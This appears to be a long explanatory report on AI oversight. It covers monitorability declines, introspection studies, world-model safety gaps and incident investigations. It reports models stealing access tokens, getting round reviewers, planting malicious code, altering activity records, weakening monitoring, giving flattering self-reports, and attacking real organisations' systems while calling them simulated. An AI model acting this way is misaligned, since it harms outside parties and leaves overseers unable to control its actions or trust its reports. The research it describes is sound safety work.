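The Institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. Skill at competition maths may also not carry over to planning theft or sabotage. Still, a roughly eightfold increase between two successive models means that many tasks that used to require written steps may no longer need them. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, but Astra can still write very little reasoning in ordinary use.

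### The Institute's forecast and what it measured

The Institute had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities to forecast how oversight would change. As Taylor summarises it, the report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and judges that it probably will without intervention. Written reasoning was the most informative signal available to monitors but was under significant pressure. Watching actions alone would catch obviously harmful behaviour but would not be enough, and methods for reading activations were not mature enough to fill the gap. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason without text would become dominant.

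The forecast was about the future, and Taylor was personally fairly positive about the situation in May. AIs that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught, for example through their written reasoning or because they admitted it.

By December, the Institute had results from pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could now solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. The report does not explain why both numbers are higher than in September.

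Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The Institute tested this only by explicitly instructing the models to do it, and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. The decline extends beyond OpenAI, as Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

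### Better behaved and harder to check

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend, but also as less monitorable. These claims are compatible because a model can misbehave less often even if people are less likely to notice when it does.

The main evidence for better behaviour comes from 54,218 real programming tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI replayed each task up to its last step and let Astra and Sol continue in a simulation. A monitor then looked for serious misconduct, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. Such cases were rare for both models, but Astra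 had about half as many. It also did better in most other tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated programming tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an attack on outside software in the Institute's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

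Astra is better behaved in many situations, but the last row is an exception. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the model only has to complete a cybersecurity exercise, but can do so by planting malicious code in other people's software. The percentages come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, which adds that the attacks became much rarer when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and AISI doesn't know how much this influenced its actions.

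In a sample of runs from that test, chosen because they were likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning every time and often exceeded them anyway. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and that their reasoning remained transparent when they did so. A monitor that reads the text would still catch a good deal of misconduct, including some attempts to escape monitoring.

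The fall from 73 flags to 34 is harder to interpret because OpenAI identified misconduct in these tasks by judging the chain of thought. If Astra writes less about what it is doing, some of its misconduct may have gone unflagged. This probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, since Astra also did much better in tests that judged its actions, such as the simulated workplaces. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the programming tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

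A model can improve while oversight of it gets worse. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 9 of those cases. A newer model misbehaves in 4, and the monitor catches 2. The newer model does less harm if nobody intervenes, but it leaves two undetected cases instead of one. An auditor who counts only the flags would see a drop from 9 to 2 and conclude that misconduct had fallen by more than three quarters, when it had fallen by 60%.

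OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It is looking into other methods, including monitoring activations. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit, for which it gives no figure, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

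## Can a machine's answers about its own state be believed?

The simplest way to learn about a machine's internal state is to ask it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and described reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the account was most likely a complete fabrication, modelled on what people write about their own work.

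### Three ways to be right

Even a correct answer may be poor evidence of the machine's present state. Suppose a delivery robot says that its battery is at 40%. It may have read the charge sensor, learned in training that batteries like its own are usually at 40% by mid-afternoon, or noticed that it was slowing down and guessed. On an ordinary day, all three methods give the right answer. But if the battery develops a fault, only an answer based on a fresh sensor reading will reveal it before the robot slows down. Once the robot slows down, the operator can see the problem too.

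Language models can be right in the same three ways. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model just because it was trained to. A model can also infer facts about itself from its own text. Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. When the temperature was low, the model correctly said so, because its replies had been consistent and unsurprising.

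Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature setting affected the text and the text affected the answer. Others also require privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which a model lacked this access. After researchers asked it for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess.

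Lindsey's definition of introspection is stricter. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not just turn an impulse to say "love" into the sentence "I am thinking about love". Lindsey did not test this last requirement directly.

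### Concept injection

Researchers need to know what a model's internal state is to check its report about that state, so Lindsey planted one. Lindsey got a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials Lindsey added the bread pattern while the model answered, and on control trials added nothing.

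A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed an injected thought, and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before naming the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength. The released models had no false positives in 100 control trials. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

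Given these numbers, a model's failure to report an injection is almost uninformative. If half of all trials contain an injection, the lack of a report lowers its probability only from 50% to about 44%. A positive report is much better evidence in that experiment, but it could be weak evidence where tampering is rare. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If someone tampers with one conversation in 1,000, a model with a 3% rate would raise about 150 false alarms for every correct report.

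Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because the models had never been trained on the task. But the prompt made the task easier by explaining what to look for. When Lindsey injected a concept and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. Even when the model succeeds, it may add details that nobody can check, such as that the thought feels "overly intense".

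Later results come largely from open models, whose activations any researcher can edit. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B also detects some injections without false alarms. Before post-training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a different model, whose training stages are public, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

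Macar and colleagues also traced how detection works. Some components of the network push it towards answering "no" by default, and others suppress those components when there is an injection. Removing the activation direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So some of the model's denials seem to come from training it to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that denied injections in its answers. Giving it accurate information in the prompt raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

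Noticing an injection is also easier than identifying it. In Macar and colleagues' modified model, only 24.1% of trials produced both a detection and the right name. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that open models often detect that something happened but guess a common word such as "apple". An auditor might take such an answer as a sign that something is wrong, but shouldn't rely on it to identify the problem.

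### Does the model detect tampering or just something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a model that passes Lindsey's detection test may only be noticing that its state is unusual, because "my activations were changed" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also labelled many of these new trials as injections. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

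There is a different problem with experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input, without any of the model's later processing, did as well as the model. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer. The model had probably been classifying the text instead of examining its own activations.

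Singh and colleagues conclude that introspection in the strong sense needs both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would produce accurate reports caused by the state they describe, but it wouldn't involve this kind of self-monitoring.

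This second requirement seems less important for an auditor, since a smoke detector is useful without having a concept of smoke. The confusion with odd prompts matters more, because an auditor who takes "someone has tampered with me" literally could look for an intruder when the cause was a strange message from a user. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models may be better at telling the two apart.

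### Can a model predict itself?

Another test for privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own answers and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model consistently predicted itself better than the second did. However, the advantage did not extend to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the models failed on questions about long answers.

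This fits an explanation called self-simulation. A model asked whether its answer to a sum would be even can work out the answer internally and check. That uses information the outsider lacks, but an auditor learns only what the model would answer, not why, and could learn the same thing by asking the model for the sum.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a similar advantage in 21 open models that had no special training for the task. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can compare its answers about grammar with the probabilities it computes. They tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. They found no clear advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were. The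 two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior and asked about different things.

### Reports about random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked about the reasons for a choice instead of its outcome. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100 for attributes such as ceiling height and floor area. The training examples showed 50 choices per character but never stated the weights.

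The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at r = .54 for GPT-4o and r = .50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of .54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Without this training, the models reached only .10 and −.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75.

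The models made their choices and reported their weights in separate conversations, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from visible choices. But in training they may have learned a fact about each character, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", separately from the preference itself. In that case, the report would stay the same even if something later changed the preference. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected.

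### Do the report and the choice have the same cause?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested for this in October by looking inside the model. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B and found that accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

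Starting from these two stages, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

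They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task came back. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount. This is good evidence that their reports and choices partly share a cause, which makes the reports grounded as well as accurate.

The result answers some of the objections from Singh and colleagues. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have inferred them from the input, and the evidence comes from the model's workings as well as its answers. But the result doesn't show second-order computation, since a model could state a stored preference the same way it states the capital of France. It also doesn't show that a model can report what happened inside it during a particular decision, because a preference learned in training is closer to a stored setting than to a passing state.

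The test isn't ready for use on a single model either, because scores varied widely among the accurate reporters and overlapped with the other models' scores. A low score is only weak evidence against a report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through an unrelated process.

### Most self-descriptions are generic

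Auditors mostly want to know about behaviour that nobody planted, such as whether a model would lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, covering sycophancy, cheating, misuse of tools and other behaviour. They then compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would do these things more often:

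| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
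| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves worked at least as well. More capable models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, whatever the subject, but it sometimes did.

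On some tests the models behaved so similarly that there was little to know about any one model in particular. They differed a lot on tests of whether agents follow company policies, but self-reports did poorly there too. That result is harder to interpret, because the models saw only the start of each task and had to forecast a long interaction.

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of a generic agent. An auditor who asks "would you ever do this?" should therefore expect a generic and overly favourable answer.

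### Checking a report against a planted state

Self-reports are most useful when they suggest something the auditor can check. If a model's answer is that income mattered most in a loan decision, the auditor can vary the income and see whether the decision changes. If its answer is that it deleted a test, the auditor can look at the files. The question "Do you have any hidden goals?" is much less useful, because the auditor has nothing to compare a "no" with, and training may have made "no" the default answer.

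Developers may be able to train models to give better reports of their own states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their internals that have a definite answer, such as which of a layer's many small subnetworks ranked highest for a given word. They learned to do this without becoming less capable. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses reports that rely on clues that tend to accompany a state instead of on the state itself. Training on examples in which researchers had changed the state itself made the reports rely less on such clues.

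To find out whether a particular kind of report works, an auditor can plant the state and ask about it, as Lindsey did, but with more controls. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can report a planted state of "urgency", and gets these results:

| What the auditor does | Model reports urgency |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 5 of 100 trials |
| Adds a random pattern that disrupts the output equally | 20 of 100 |
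| Adds the urgency pattern | 60 of 100 |
| Shows the model the text it wrote under that pattern, with the pattern removed | 45 of 100 |

Direct access to the state adds only about 15 percentage points to the rate at which the model reports urgency. Reports rise from 5 trials to 60, but the model reports urgency in 45 trials just from reading its own altered text.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) ran a test with these controls on three open models in November. The planted pattern was a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. The models almost never reported it. In the main test of the two smaller models, a model named pain in only one setting. It did so in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Keeping the pattern active while the model answered made little difference.

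Yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, and the state affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16–29% under the sadness pattern. An auditor who relied on the model's answers would have missed a state that made it destructive.

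This pattern made the models write words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain, so "pain" may be a poor label for it. A poor label could explain why the models didn't choose "pain" from a list, but not why they usually said that nothing had changed.

A good result on such a test can also mislead. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a probe and 11.1% for guessing. But when they made the disturbance six layers later, the model's score fell to 37.7%. A probe could also locate the disturbance 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report it without any broader access to its own workings.

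A model that reports one state accurately may fail to report another. Ferrara trained small add-ons that let the two smaller models report the planted states perfectly on new tasks, but models with similar add-ons often answered "nothing" when the state was new. An auditor would therefore need to plant each kind of state that matters. For a hidden motive, the closest available test uses a model deliberately trained to have one, as in Anthropic's auditing game, but a motive that arose by accident may be harder for the model to report.

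## What happens when the machine's internal world is wrong?

Even a perfect readout of a machine's internal model can show something false, as with the delivery robot whose wheels slipped on ice. That example was made up, but researchers have produced the same problem in a laboratory.

### A camera that cannot see heat

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm two tasks inspired by cooking. In one, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from rising above 72°C. They trained two world models of the same general kind as DreamerV3. One received only ordinary camera images, and the other also received thermal images.

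Each world model had a safety filter, a program that takes over when it predicts the robot's current behaviour will end in overheating. The robot would otherwise have left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with heat images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed to in 85% of its trials.

Kim and colleagues describe an estimation gap, in which the machine's observations do not reveal whether it is currently breaking a safety limit. Wax just above a temperature limit can look much like wax just below it, so a model trained only on ordinary images may never learn to represent temperature. That is worse than being unsure of the temperature, because an engineer who writes a simulator by hand at least knows that temperature is a variable and can record how uncertain the estimate is.

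The camera-only filter took over, often earlier than necessary, but the action it then chose usually left the pan where it was. A comparison of the two world models suggests why. When the researchers gave them the same sequence of lifting movements, both predicted how the view would change, but the camera-only model also predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Someone watching its decoded images would have seen the pan rise as it should, with no sign that the safety prediction was wrong.

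### How 87% accuracy can hide a weak signal

To find such gaps before anyone relies on the robot, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from the encoded camera image whether the wax was too hot. It was right 87% of the time, which sounds adequate. But a high score is easy to get when most moments are safe. Suppose a probe judges 100 moments, of which 85 are safe:

| | Probe answers "safe" | Probe answers "too hot" |
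|---|---|---|
| 85 safe moments | 83 | 2 |
| 15 overheated moments | 11 | 4 |

This probe is right 87 times out of 100 but misses 11 of the 15 cases of overheating. A probe that always output "safe" would be right 85 times. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on safe and overheated moments, which gives about 62% here. The real probe's balanced accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

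The researchers preferred a measure called normalised mutual information. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the label Y ("safe" or "too hot") before anyone looks at the image X, and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Then:

normalised mutual information = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

A score of 0 means that the image gives no information about the label, and 1 means that it fully determines the label. The ordinary camera scored 0.221 and the thermal camera 0.801, so the ordinary images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty. These figures are rough because the final evaluation used only a tenth of the 40 recorded runs. An auditor repeating the test would also need a thermal camera or a thermometer, at least during testing, to measure the true temperature.

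### Spills that the robot could see but not foresee

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate and had to avoid spilling rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, meaning the machine can recognise a failure but can't reliably predict it.

In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

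The mutual-information test covers only the present moment, so it does not detect a prediction gap, and the ordinary camera scored 0.962 on it. The researchers therefore also had each model predict 16 steps ahead without new observations. Overall, both models got about 98% of outcomes right. When they disagreed, the camera-only model was right 25% of the time and the model with touch 75%.

Both problems can be reduced without adding a sensor to the working robot, but the robot becomes more cautious. For the wax, the researchers trained a model that took in only camera images but had to predict thermal images as well. With this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not judge the temperature well, so it stepped in earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the version with a thermal camera.

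For the rice, the researchers lowered the predicted risk at which the robot had to stop. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose a limit that would let through about 12% of such cases, which was a 2% predicted risk for the camera-only robot and 24% for the robot with touch. Each robot then poured in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the robot with touch poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only robot in 18%.

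### What a faithful world model would be

Kim and colleagues tested for particular hazards. A more general definition of a correct world model comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, published in October. Let s be the true state of the world and a an action. The function f gives the state that really follows, r gives the latent state that the model computes for a true state, and f̂ is the model's own prediction. The model is faithful if, for every state and action:

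f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

On the left, the model encodes the situation and then predicts the result of the action, while on the right, the action happens and the model encodes the actual result. Suppose a cart is at the 1-metre mark, rolling at 2 metres per second. If the model encodes this and predicts half a second ahead, it should reach the same latent state as if it had waited half a second and encoded the cart at the 2-metre mark.

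The definition also requires different true states to have different latent states. Without that condition, a model that encoded every situation as zero would meet the definition, because it would always correctly predict zero. A cooking model that left out temperature could meet it in the same way.

To measure how well predictions match, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider run a model forward without new observations and compare the predicted latent states with the ones its encoder computes from what really happened. They call the result latent rollout consistency, and a faithful model would score 100%. They tested DreamerV3 and two other systems on three simple simulated tasks. One task was to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and keep it balanced. The results below are for the other two systems, TD-MPC2, which learns from task rewards, and LeWM, which learns only to predict and plans afterwards:

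| System and input | Consistency after 30 steps | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true positions and velocities | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true positions and velocities | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

The two versions of TD-MPC2 did the task about equally well, but one could barely predict its own latent states even a fraction of a second ahead. An agent trained on reward has to keep only the information that helps it score, and the part of its network that chooses actions may make up for poor predictions. LeWM with images, by contrast, predicted accurately across 30 steps but could not do the task, which takes longer.

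A probe can miss the fault too. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a perfect simulator's predictions, probes could still read the true state from each latent state without error, because only the predictions were wrong. The tasks were deliberately simple and had no randomness. The researchers present their results as counterexamples, not as proof that all such models fail, but that is enough to show that an auditor can't conclude from good performance that a system's world model is accurate.

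In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that information sufficient for a task may be insufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a fact the machine needs to choose a safe action.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

The standard way to check a running machine is to compare what it predicted with what a sensor then measures. Suppose a robot predicts that it will be 2.0 metres from a wall, and a laser rangefinder measures 2.5 metres. Whether the half-metre difference matters depends on how large an error the engineers expect.

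Say the prediction has a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 0.08 metres and the rangefinder one of 0.06 metres. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.1 metres. The squared normalised error is then:

((2.5 − 2.0) / 0.1)² = 25

If the model and the sensor are working as assumed, and their errors follow a bell curve, this number stays below 3.84 in 95% of checks. A value of 25 would come up by chance less than once in a million checks, so at least one of these assumptions is almost certainly wrong.

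A healthy machine's score will still exceed 3.84 in 5% of checks. For a robot that makes ten checks a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average, so engineers usually set a higher threshold or look at several errors together. The score also depends on the uncertainty set in the software. If the engineers had put the combined standard deviation at 0.5 metres instead of 0.1, the same half-metre error would score only 1 and pass. Even when the score is 25, engineers can't tell the cause from the score alone. The prediction may be wrong, the rangefinder may be faulty, or someone may have opened a door in the wall.

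As with Cicerobot, the check is unreliable if one faulty camera supplies both the estimate and the measurement. Suppose a knock to the camera makes everything seem half a metre closer. The robot predicts 2.0 metres, the camera measures 2.0 metres, and the error is zero, although the wall is 2.5 metres away. A separate rangefinder would expose the fault, but a second camera of the same type might not if fog or a shared software bug affected both.

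Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about using one world model to evaluate another system. If the two share training data or internal representations, a single flaw can affect both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The independent sensor also has to measure the right thing. An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature, so its images could match the cooking robot's predictions even when the wax was too hot.

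### What the log of a fatal crash revealed

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had recorded how its software classified her and where it predicted she would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board used this record to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

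| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car's radar detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it lost track of how she was moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A video of the road would have shown the car failing to brake, and a viewer might have concluded that its sensors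 had missed her.

Discarding the history would probably have weakened a prediction-error check as well. If someone keeps walking across a road while the software predicts that she is stationary, the error grows. But it can't grow if the software keeps starting again with what it treats as a new object.

The log also showed a fault in how the software responded to danger. The software correctly recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Its internal world had been wrong for more than four seconds. It was about right in the last second, but the rule for acting on it was bad, and better perception would not have fixed that rule.

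### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

Investigators could separate those faults because Uber's software stored its estimates under labels its programmers had chosen. Separating them is much harder in a language-model agent, because its written reasoning and activations give only partial evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in an exercise about a fictional target. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models' written reasoning often referred to the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the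 exercise.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that conclusion. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. By then it had also found a fourth incident, which it has not yet studied in the same depth.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while trying to finish a task.

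Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to almost zero by the time it took its most harmful step, although the evidence that the systems were real had been growing.

Anthropic also used the autoencoders to turn the model's activations into sentences describing them. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, these descriptions suggested that it was real. Because the descriptions are often false, Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

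### False belief or bad conduct?

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A practical test is to change the information in front of the model and see whether its conduct changes, as researchers did when they edited the Sokoban agent's plan. If a model attacks a real company only because it takes the company for a simulation, convincing evidence that the company is real should stop it. Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with such changes:

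| Model | How its reasoning described the target | Change that made little difference | Change that stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Hints that the system was real | A flat statement that it was live on the public internet |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A real company's name | A sentence added to its reasoning that the target was real |
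| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The research model's case comes closest to a plain false belief. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It backed off in every replay when the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning asserting that the target was real, and in none when the sentence asserted that the target was simulated. But this was not entirely an honest mistake, since the model judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while a copy that saw each piece separately judged 66% to be. Seeing a real company's name had stopped the model in the original run, but did so in only 5.5% of replays.

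When asked whether the target was a real company, Opus 4.7 correctly answered yes 89% of the time. But it assumed that it had permission, because the target was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional company, and it almost never checked. An auditor who checked only whether the model recognized the target as real would have missed its error about what it was allowed to do.

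Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. At one decision point, hints that the system was real raised the share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the hints, so its written doubts had little effect on what it did. The flat statement stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Whether its targets were real therefore affected its behaviour, but only when it was nearly certain that they were.

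The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. It had not specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In the most serious case, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent concluded that "the consequences are genuine" and continued.

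Follow-up tests in October make bad conduct a more likely explanation for that incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even after researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm. In replays from one point in the run, it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, so false belief and bad conduct are hard to distinguish even in these tests.

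Training may have encouraged the false belief. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, where "this is a simulation" is the right answer, and Anthropic suggests this may bias them towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. But a model that causes harm whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake is dangerous even if it is usually right.

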